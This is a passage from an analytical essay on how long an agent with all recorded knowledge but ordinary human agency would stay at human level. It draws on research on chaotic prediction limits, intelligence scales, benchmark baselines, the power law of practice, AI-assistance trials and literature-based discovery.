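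Lee's other argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. Lee says that much valuable knowledge is in people's heads and in companies' private databases. If "everything ever recorded" includes those databases, the agent in the thought experiment would have their contents, but it would still lack what is only in people's heads.

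The agent could still ask them, and it would learn about its own street about as fast as the manager next door, so local knowledge would give neither manager a lasting advantage.

### What nobody could know in advance

Some facts are out of reach for everyone. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for AI Impacts, discusses chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

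Heninger (2023) gives pinball as a simpler example. Each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After n bounces, an initial uncertainty u₀ has become:

u = u₀ × 5ⁿ

Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 244 million. A player who knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom, a ten-millionth of a millimetre, could be wrong by up to 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, about the size of a disk. If she knew it only to a hundredth of a millimetre, she would reach the same error after about five bounces, so a measurement 100,000 times as precise gains her only seven more. An agent with every book on pinball would face the same limit, because the books do not contain the position of this particular ball.

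Heninger and Johnson accept that intelligence remains useful in such cases. Averages are often predictable, though in some systems even they change unpredictably. A shopkeeper who can't tell which customers will come on a given Tuesday may still know roughly how many to expect. Heninger and Johnson also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, but they present this as an open question.

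Other writers doubt that these limits would keep a machine near human level. The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts the limits but argues that a machine could still outsmart people. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* says that people usually control things by staying out of situations that only a genius could handle. A commenter on the forum version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* would ask a machine for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. The commenter considers it a separate question whether machines could do much better than people.

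The commenter is right to separate the two questions. A limit on prediction keeps the agent comparable to people only where people are close to that limit. Professional weather forecasters are fairly close to the limit for forecasting rain two weeks ahead, so the agent could not beat them by much. But it could do far better than a typical adult without a forecast, who is nowhere near the limit.

### Time, access and feedback

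The agent could learn much of what nobody has written down, but it would need the same conditions as people, including time. The more advanced TEA lasers could take several weeks to build because their parts were complicated to machine, and reading faster would not shorten the machining.

The agent would also need access to people who already have the skill. Collins traced twelve links through which laboratories learned to build the laser, and eleven of them involved some other connection, such as an old friendship or earlier exchanges of information. Nearly every laboratory preferred to help those who had something to offer in return. The agent would have plenty to offer, and it would ask good questions when its hosts volunteered nothing. But it would have no former colleagues, and a laboratory worried about competitors might not let it in.

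The agent would also need feedback that showed what to change, and a laser's failure doesn't reveal its cause. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why it failed, and gave up. A scientist told Collins that some large lasers worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. If the days are independent, even a sound laser of this kind will fail five days in a row about a third of the time. Knowing every textbook on lasers would help the agent guess what was wrong, but it might still have to wait a week or more to learn whether it was right.

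## The view that there is no single human level to stay at

Some philosophers deny that there is a human level at which the agent could stay. They hold that no fact settles whether vast knowledge combined with ordinary agency is above, below or at human level. People who disagree about whether the agent would stay at human level briefly or for a long time both assume that such a level exists.

### The argument against a single scale

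Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticize the "linear model", on which all intelligent beings have a place, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Their argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers.
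2. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no finite being can succeed in all of them.
3. A being can do very well at some of them and badly at others, and beings with different designs have different strengths and weaknesses.
4. Nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list the goals and environments and decide how much each one counts.
5. A single score for overall intelligence needs such a list and such weights, so any single score is arbitrary.

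Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that even if abilities tend to go together in people, that is at best a correlation within one species. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that alone doesn't show that they can do whatever a person can.

Someone could divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts and calculate that a machine's intelligence is 3.56, but someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think human abilities provide a neutral standard either, since people learn languages easily and are bad at abstract logic. Judging a machine by this particular mix of abilities would be like a dolphin judging people by their skills underwater.

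The imagined agent fits this argument well because it is exceptional only in its knowledge. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is flexible reasoning about new problems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there is no straightforward, non-arbitrary way to weigh one against the other.

But the argument is weaker against this agent than against real AI systems. By assumption the agent is nowhere worse than a typical adult, so it scores higher than one as long as knowledge counts for something. The weights matter only when we compare it with experts and top performers. In the invented scores used earlier, the agent has 100 for knowledge and 50 for agency, and a top performer has 90 for each. If knowledge counts for a share w of the total, the agent scores 100w + 50(1 − w), which is more than 90 only if w is above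 0.8. So the agent has already passed the best people if knowledge is nine-tenths of intelligence, but is well behind them, at 75 against 90, if knowledge is half.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so some comparisons have the same result under all reasonable weights. If the agent's agency also rose above 90, it would be ahead of the top performer under any weights. The end of its time at human level would then be blurred, lasting from the day it passes the best people under the most favourable weights to the day it passes them under all weights.

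Real AI systems have deficits as well as strengths. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls them "savant systems" and warns that people who expect a human-like AI to arrive before a superhuman one might be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who build on her work, likewise expect AI to acquire a broad range of abilities without ever going through a stage at which it looks human overall. If they are right, there will be no period at human level to measure.

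Other philosophers disagree. According to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Eddy Chen, David Danks and two colleagues answer yes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument counts against quick verdicts in either direction. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as people do with optical illusions, and that mistake alone doesn't make it less intelligent than people. Similarly, Luna may well be a worse manager than a human because it forgot the attendance policy, but that doesn't show it is less intelligent overall.

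### Which people set the baseline

Even for a single task, researchers get a "human level" by testing a particular group of people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found the same faults in many comparisons between people and AI models. Samples were small or chosen for convenience, people and models answered different sets of questions, and researchers did not report how uncertain their results were.

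SuperGLUE, an older set of ten language tests, shows how much such details matter. By 2023 the best specialized systems outscored people on six of the ten. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, note that for most of the tests the human score came from only 100 questions, in one case 3% of the number the machines had to answer. On one reading test the human workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and this low pay may explain part of the gap between human and machine scores.

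For most of the tests, the human score was also based on the majority answer of several workers, usually five, but for a test of word meanings researchers averaged individual scores. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The average score is then 80%, but a majority of five is right 94% of the time. A machine that scores 90% would be above or below the same five people, depending on how researchers combined their answers.

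Recent tests differ just as much in whom they use. *VISTA* (2026), which tests AI on visual games and puzzles, takes its human references from three groups: 486 members of the general public playing games for the first time, 106 people recruited online, and 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the time horizons of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, used people recruited through the researchers' professional networks. They solved 495 problems in 733 attempts, and only the successful attempts set the human time for a problem. Leaving out the failures makes the baseline stricter than a typical person's performance.

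*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can build AI agents. Two people attempted each task, and both could use an AI coding assistant. The AI did worse than the better of the two on most tasks, but this compares AI with people who could also use AI.

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that a surprising number of benchmarks claim to measure human-like performance without any human data. When its researchers asked people, the answers they got often differed from those the benchmarks treated as correct. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests in chemistry and biology, would have developers state how many people they tested, how those people were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. That would make human baselines easier to interpret, but somebody would still have to decide which people to compare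 the machine with.

### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues keep people as the reference, but they want to replace the convenient sample with everybody alive. They rate each test question on 18 separate dimensions, including attention, logical reasoning, understanding other minds and five kinds of knowledge. The level L of a question depends on the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

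L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the logarithm and is unrelated to the B in the earlier formula for time at human level. Success becomes B times rarer with each level. With B = 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, because 10² = 100. A question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3, and one that half the world can answer is at about 0.3. A machine's level on a dimension then corresponds to a share of humanity, not a share of the participants in a particular study.

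Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues estimate p. They started with human results from five sources: the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, a two-minute reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, a set of questions that 189 people in Britain and the United States had answered. They then gave language models each question, its success rate and a description of the people who answered it, and asked the models to estimate how the whole world would do.

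One PISA question, for example, gives a formula that links a man's steps per minute to his pace length, and asks how fast he walks. Only 19% of the 15-year-olds got it right. The language model has to adjust that figure for adults who have forgotten their algebra, people with little schooling, and many other differences. If the adjusted figure is 10%, the question is at level 1.

Romero and colleagues tested the method on groups whose results they already knew, having the models predict a whole group's results from those of one part of it. The models were wrong by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS. Assuming that one country's TIMSS results held for the whole group did about as well, with an average error of 13 points, and it ranked the questions by difficulty better than any of the models did. For a group of countries that included Singapore, Finland,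 Egypt and Indonesia, the models' predictions had almost no correlation with the real results. Extrapolating to the whole world is a larger step than any of these, and nobody can check it directly.

They also found that different dimensions need different bases. "Volume" reflects how long a task takes a competent person. Each step up in volume cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32, compared with about five for knowledge and less than two for comprehension. A machine at level 3 in both volume and knowledge on the original scales may look equally good at both, but fewer people could match it in volume.

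With the scales adjusted this way, Romero and colleagues report that current AI stands higher in knowledge than in other dimensions, compared with people. This is a milder version of the profile in the thought experiment. The size of the difference is less certain, because it depends on language models' estimates of how people worldwide would perform. The scale for understanding other minds is especially weak. Questions it rated as harder came out as easier for people, probably because the data contained too few hard ones. A machine's ability to manage employees is therefore among the things this method measures least well.

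The world's population is also a lenient standard. It includes babies and people with dementia, so a machine may reach "human level" more easily than it would if compared with healthy, educated adults, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparable at what, and for how long in each

If ability has separate dimensions, the agent may stay comparable to people for a different length of time in each. We can set a rough upper limit to the human range at the point where only one person in 100,000 can match the agent, which is level 5 with a base of 10. The agent's knowledge is past this limit on the first day, so it spends no time in the human range there. In planning, it starts at the level of a typical adult, about 0.3. If it gains half a level a year, it reaches the limit in (5 − 0.3) / 0.5, or a little over nine years. If it gains two levels a year in logical reasoning, it takes less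 than two and a half years. These rates are invented, but they show why an average of the three times would describe the agent poorly.

Level 5 is still far from the best person alive. About 80,000 of the world's eight billion people could answer a question at that level, and a question that only one person could answer would be near level 10. School tests and short reasoning tests contain little information about people at these levels, so a scale built on them can show when a machine passes the typical person much better than when it passes the best one.

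### Why people still want an overall score

Employers and competitors have to compare overall results. An employer has to choose either the agent or an experienced manager, even if a profile describes each with 18 numbers, and a shop loses customers to a rival that is better overall.

This is a good objection for a particular job. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is about all possible goals, but an employer has particular goals, which set the weights. With the invented scores from before, if knowledge makes up nine-tenths of a job, the agent beats the top performer by 95 to 90. If it makes up half, the top performer wins by 90 to 75. The agent would therefore stay at human level for a different length of time in each job, and we can infer little about one job from another. An employer may not need the overall comparison if the work can be split, with the agent doing the tax returns and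 a person managing the staff.

A broader defence of overall scores is that AI models that rank high on one test usually rank high on others. Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single index of general capability, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The *ADELE technical blog*, however, contrasts two studies from 2023, one of which found a single general factor in language models while the other found three.

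These correlations support using one number to rank AI models against each other, but they support ranking AI against people less well. If all models knew more than people but planned worse, their knowledge and planning scores could still be perfectly correlated, and the correlation would not show where people belong on the scale. One attempt to add groups of people to such an index also tried splitting it into four skills.

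*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also points out that equal steps on Epoch AI's index need not be equal gains in capability, just as going from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. An overall score can still show when a machine passes a given person, because that only requires ranking the two. But predicting the date from a yearly rate of gain, as the formula for time at human level does, requires steps of equal size.

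## How practice turns knowledge into skill

If Ryle and Polanyi were right that knowledge alone is not skill, the agent has to practise. How long its reading would keep it ahead of people depends on how practice works, which psychologists have studied in detail.

### From facts to procedures

The psychologist Paul Fitts, later with Michael Posner, divided skill learning into three stages. In the cognitive stage, learners know roughly what to do and often talk themselves through it. In the associative stage, they find and remove their errors and stop talking themselves through the task. In the autonomous stage, they keep improving gradually, often for as long as they practise.

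Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposes a mechanism behind these stages. He distinguishes facts from procedures, which are rules of the form "if this is the goal and this is the situation, do that". A beginner has only facts about the new skill and applies them using general procedures she already has, such as trying each method on a list in turn. This is slow because she has to recall each fact and keep it in working memory, which can hold only a little information at once.

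Anderson's simplest example is dialling a telephone number. The first time someone calls Mary on 432-2815, he recalls the number, applies a general rule to dial the first digit, and then applies another rule to dial each digit that follows. With repetition, successive rules merge into a single step, and the digits become part of the rule, so he no longer has to recall them. He ends up with one rule, which is to dial 432-2815 if the goal is to call Mary. Anderson calls this process knowledge compilation. Some people can then dial a number they can no longer recite.

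He saw the same change in a student learning geometry. The first problem that required the side-angle-side rule, which says that two triangles match if two sides and the angle between them match, was slow work. The student reread the rule, checked it one side at a time and lost track of things he had just worked out. A few problems later, he recognized at once that the rule applied, without repeating its wording.

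An agent that learns as a typical adult does would start with the facts about every skill but the procedures for very few. Practice would then improve only a few skills at a time, because compiled rules are narrow. A rule for dialing Mary's number, for example, doesn't help with dialing anyone else's. Even if the agent knew the textbooks of surgery, plumbing and retail equally well, a month of running a shop would make it faster only at that job.

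Anderson thinks it would be dangerous to turn the whole record into procedures at once, because procedures control behaviour directly. He imagines telling a gullible child that if you want something, you can assume it has already happened. A child who stored this as a procedure would stop trying to get anything, whereas one who stored it as a fact would soon notice that it was false and ignore it. The record contains plenty of bad advice, so the agent would have the same reason to try out what it has read before relying on it.

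### The power law of practice

Practice produces large gains at first and smaller ones later. The best-known formula for this is the power law of practice:

T = T₁ × N⁻ᵇ

T₁ is the time the first attempt takes, T is the time the Nth attempt takes, and b sets how steeply the time falls. Anderson reports that b is usually between 0.1 and 0.6. If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in practice halves the time, so the tenth attempt takes half as long as the first and the hundredth a quarter.

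In one experiment Anderson cites, people practised reading inverted text. The fitted curve, with b at 0.44, falls from about 15 minutes for the first page to about two minutes for the hundredth. Similar curves describe motor skills, memory retrieval and, "suspiciously" in Anderson's view, machine building by whole factories.

In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that the power law describes groups better than individuals. On their account, each person improves exponentially, so every attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save. The power law appears when researchers average the times of people who learn at different rates.

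An invented example with two learners shows how this could happen. Both take 60 minutes at first. The fast learner halves her time every 10 attempts and the slow one every 100. Their average time first halves after 26 attempts, but the next halving takes another 74 and each one after that takes about 100. The average therefore improves more slowly over time, although neither learner's rate of improvement has changed.

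The same three researchers later wrote *Refining the Law of Practice* with Nathan Evans. They object that both formulas assume improvement slows steadily from the start, when there are sometimes clear exceptions. In most of the kinds of experiment the paper covers, the results favoured a "delayed exponential" law, in which people improve slowly at first and the exponential gains come later.

### A head start of 100 attempts

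Suppose the agent's knowledge is worth 100 attempts, so its first attempt is as fast as a novice's 101st. The novice's first attempt takes an hour, and both then practise at the same rate, with b at 0.3. These figures are invented except for b, which is within Anderson's usual range.

| Attempt | Novice's time (minutes) | Agent's time (minutes) | Agent's time as a share of the novice's |
|---|---|---|---|
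| 1st | 60.0 | 15.0 | 25% |
| 10th | 30.1 | 14.6 | 49% |
| 100th | 15.1 | 12.2 | 81% |
| 1,000th | 7.6 | 7.3 | 97% |
| 10,000th | 3.79 | 3.77 | 99.7% |

The agent starts four times as fast as the novice, but by the 10,000th attempt it is less than a second faster. It is still 100 attempts ahead, but 100 more attempts make almost no difference to someone who has already made 10,000.

A head start therefore fades if both practise at the same rate, and it fades sooner when the task comes up more often. Under this formula, the novice takes about a fifth longer than the agent once she has practised as much as the head start was worth. A cashier might serve 100 customers in a day, but a surgeon who performs a rare operation once a month needs more than eight years to do it 100 times, so the agent's lead could last for much of her career.

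The exponential law gives a similar result. Suppose that nobody can do the task in under three minutes, and that the time above three minutes halves every 50 attempts. With the same head start, the agent begins at about 17 minutes and the novice at 60. After 500 attempts each, the agent is only two and a half seconds faster, because both have nearly reached the limit. If improvement starts slowly, as the delayed version of the law implies, a head start helps more early on, because it may carry the agent past the slow period.

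All these formulas describe how fast people do a task they repeat many times. They are less informative about how good the result is, or about work in which the situation keeps changing, such as managing staff.

### When the lead would last

The conclusion changes if knowledge also makes the agent learn faster. If the agent has no head start but its learning rate, b, is 0.4 while the novice's is still 0.3, their first attempts take equally long. By the 100th attempt the agent needs 63% of the novice's time, and by the 10,000th it needs 40%. Unlike a head start, which matters most at the beginning, a faster learning rate matters more the longer both of them practise.

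There is some reason to think knowledge could have this effect. Three of Anderson's geometry students could attempt proofs right after reading the textbook's short explanation, but all three seriously misunderstood when a rule justifies a step. Two checked that the rule's conclusion matched the line they had to justify but ignored the rule's conditions. They needed further instruction to correct this. An agent that had read about common student mistakes might have recognized its own sooner and wasted fewer attempts.

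Anderson's theory also suggests how knowledge could slow the agent down. People take longer to say whether a letter belongs to a list they have memorized if the list is longer. Anderson explains this by proposing that each item is less active in memory when a person has to keep more items in mind. The effect shrinks as people practise with the same list. If the agent's memory worked like a person's, having a thousand relevant facts about each customer's complaint could slow its first replies.

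The agent might also have a faster learning rate if it forgot less. In Anderson's theory, b would be 1 for a simple task if people forgot none of their practice, and forgetting lowers it. But by "forgetting" he means the weakening of procedures, which neither perfect recall of everything in print nor a complete record of the agent's own attempts would prevent.

Knowledge could also raise the best performance that any amount of practice can produce. Suppose the novice's method takes at least three minutes, and the agent has read about one that can take two. Once both have practised enough to reach these limits, the agent will take a third less time. This lead is permanent only if the novice never hears of the better method. If the method is easy to describe, a colleague can tell her about it, although she may then need a lot of practice to use it well.

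All of this assumes that one agent practises at a human pace, and leaves aside many copies practising at once.

### Novices in a laboratory

Nobody can test the imagined agent, but people who get help from AI are a rough substitute, because they have ordinary human agency and suddenly have much easier access to recorded knowledge.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a real biology laboratory to attempt five tasks without any teaching. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did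 not know which group each participant was in.

The main test was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants.

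Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model that combined evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the language models may have had no effect or even done some harm.

The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its designers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the core sequence. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

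Some of the other results suggest that language models gave participants a head start. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and on one task they succeeded about six days sooner on average, but they did not clearly finish more often. Anderson thinks any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours to learn reasonably well. The trial lasted 156 hours, or about 31 hours for each task, so many participants in both groups may have needed more practice.

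Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach some parts of laboratory work better than text does. The models also often gave wrong answers on one task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

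The internet group also had plenty of recorded knowledge, so the trial compared two ways of using it and is weak evidence about how much knowledge itself is worth. It is better evidence that easier access to knowledge did not quickly make beginners competent at physical work, at least with the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of what the most capable systems could do.

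### Customer support

AI help made a clearer difference in an office job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant to different workers at different times. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced resolved about 30% more. Workers with two months of experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months and no assistant. The most experienced and skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

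A head start that fades with experience would produce roughly this pattern. Suppose the assistant is worth four months of experience and b is 0.3. A worker with two months' experience would perform like one with six and handle about 39% more problems per hour, while a worker with five years' experience would gain only about 2%. The calculation is crude because the company's workers had the assistant's help throughout. It also can't explain why quality fell among the best workers, who followed the suggestions more closely over time although this made their conversations slightly worse.

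Workers also seem to have learned from the assistant. When it broke down and made no suggestions, those who had been using it still did better than before they got it. The improvement was larger for those who had followed its advice closely. The less skilled workers also began to write more like the skilled ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant may have learned from the best workers' chats what those workers do, and passed it on to everyone else. If so, beginners received some of the results of other people's practice, including habits those people might not have been able to describe. This was possible because the whole job is done in text. A worker can paste a good reply into a chat, but a beginner in a laboratory still has to carry out the instructions by hand.

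*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a similar improvement in speed. AI help shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but it did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days. The workers may have become faster and more pleasant to deal with without permanently solving more problems.

### Persuasion

Persuading people by text is closer to a skill that consists of knowledge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

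The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
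| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | about 14 |

Practice made surprisingly little difference here. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the tournament winners, who had practised for about three hours. Much of the canvassers' experience may have been in spoken conversation, which could partly explain this. Coaching also had little effect on the debaters. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they were about one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

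The AI's main advantage was the amount of information it delivered. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

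However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, so they must have gone from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive.

The claims also didn't have to be true. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. Persuasion therefore depended partly on the ability to produce a plausible claim at the right moment, which isn't quite the same as knowledge.

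The AI's advantage also extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average. But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

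The slowed-down AI is a better guide to the imagined agent than the unrestricted AI, because the thought experiment adds knowledge but not speed. The slowed-down AI was about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person and as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. It also wrote fluently, which the imagined agent might not, so the comparison probably overstates the agent's ability. Still, the result suggests that in a skill like persuasion, knowledge could take an agent close to the top of the human range on its first day, and that going much further would require something else, such as speed.

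## What access to all recorded knowledge yields in discoveries

A typical adult who had read everything published could make some discoveries just by connecting two known facts. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published work but have not been drawn. For example, one group of researchers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. The idea that A might affect C goes unnoticed if nobody reads both literatures.

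### Fish oil and cold fingers

Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and blood vessels that narrowed too readily. A separate literature reported that fish oil thinned the blood, reduced clumping and relaxed the vessels. Swanson was not a medical researcher, but he had read both sets of papers and suggested that fish oil might help.

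*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil daily. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Fish oil helped only patients with the primary form, which has no underlying disease. Among these patients, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. The paper reports this difference as borderline significant (p = 0.05). But counting the ways those six patients could have been divided between the groups suggests that chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to fish oil about one time in eight. The abstract does not mention Swanson, so the researchers may have had the idea independently.

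A typical adult could easily do this reasoning, so a discovery of this kind comes almost entirely from knowledge. The hard part is choosing which facts to compare. If medicine had 10,000 separate literatures (an invented figure), there would be about 50 million pairs of them. An agent that considered one pair a minute, day and night, would need 95 years. If it found a treatment worth trying in one pair in 1,000, it would have 50,000 to test, each in a trial like the one with fish oil.

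### How many years of training the agent would skip

Research literatures become disconnected partly because nobody has time to master them all. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors respond by studying longer and specialising more narrowly, which makes them rely more on teams.

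Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their great contributions rose by five or six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight after adjusting for nationality and field. The US National Bureau of Economic Research summarizes these findings in *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*.

If longer study explains the whole rise of eight years, a scientist who would have started original work at 25 in 1900 now starts at about 33. If she retires at 65, she works for 32 years instead of 40. An agent that skipped those eight years would have a quarter more working time, which is useful but well within the human range. It would also skip some of the study already needed in 1900, but it could not skip learning laboratory work, which takes practice. If a scientist trains from 18 to 30 and spends half that time reading (again an invented share), the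 agent saves six years. Six to eight years is therefore a reasonable guess for one field.

Scientists may also be older for reasons other than having more to learn. Researchers quoted on the blog Nintil attribute 13% of the rise in the average age of the scientific workforce to the ageing of workers in general. Nintil also discusses whether funders are biased against young scientists, who now get their first grants later.

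The agent saves much more time when a problem needs several fields, because it has them all in one memory. A person who spent six years reading in each of ten fields would need 60 years, so people form teams instead. A team of ten specialists contains 45 pairs, any of which might hold the two halves of an idea, and most pairs will never have the conversation that would put the halves together.

### Why language models had connected so little

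Language models already had something like this breadth in 2023, which led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to ask why they had not used it to discover anything. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), Patel says that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice that two things cause related symptoms and see a possible cure. Swanson made this kind of connection. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the post, had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them. By February 2025 Tabarrok was less sure, and Patel said he had heard no good answer.

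The essayist Gwern suggests that models lack anything like daydreaming. People keep thinking about problems in the background and occasionally notice a connection they weren't looking for, whereas a chatbot does nothing until somebody types a question. Gwern imagines expensive models that daydream mainly to produce training data for cheaper ones. A reader of Patel's questions on Dwarkesh similarly argues that chatting with one unchanging model, with almost no context, is a poor way to draw new knowledge out of it.

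Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the problem is what models are trained to do. According to Slashdot, he thinks they fill in the blanks between existing facts, while a breakthrough requires questioning those facts and asking something unexpected. This explains why there had been no new Einstein, but it answers Patel less well, because the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was one of those blanks.

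Patel may also expect too much of people. Millions looked at maps on which South America and Africa seem to fit together before anyone proposed that continents move. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace saw that nature could do something similar. All of these people knew the relevant facts, but almost none made the connection.

Patel's expectation still fits the imagined agent better than it fits a chatbot. With a typical adult's agency, the agent would keep thinking about a patient after the appointment and would remember every paper relevant to the case. It would probably make some discoveries like Swanson's without being asked. But its attention would be as limited as a person's, so it would not examine most of the 50 million pairs.

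### How discoveries feed later reasoning

Each connection the agent makes and records adds to the knowledge it can use, which makes the next problem easier. If a trial confirms that fish oil helps with Raynaud's syndrome, the agent can start from that fact when it studies another disease in which blood vessels narrow too easily.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, on records of human games, from which a neural network learned which moves looked promising. A search procedure then examined those moves several turns ahead and found better moves than the network could find alone. DeepMind had the program play against itself and trained the network on the results, which gave the next search a better starting point. AlphaGo could keep improving with the same search procedure because the knowledge stored in the network kept improving.

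An agent that never reasons better than a typical adult could therefore still make progress for a long time. Science has progressed this way for centuries, even though human brains have hardly changed. But each conclusion needs a reliable check, because a false one that enters the record will mislead later reasoning. The result of a Go game provides that check as soon as the game ends, while medical conclusions have to wait for trials. Human rivals can also learn from the trial results once they are published.

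### Old solutions and new proofs

Mathematicians can now check results quickly too, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Lean has made mathematics the easiest field in which to see what AI systems can discover. Many of the early claims of AI discoveries concerned problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of them.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, said that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

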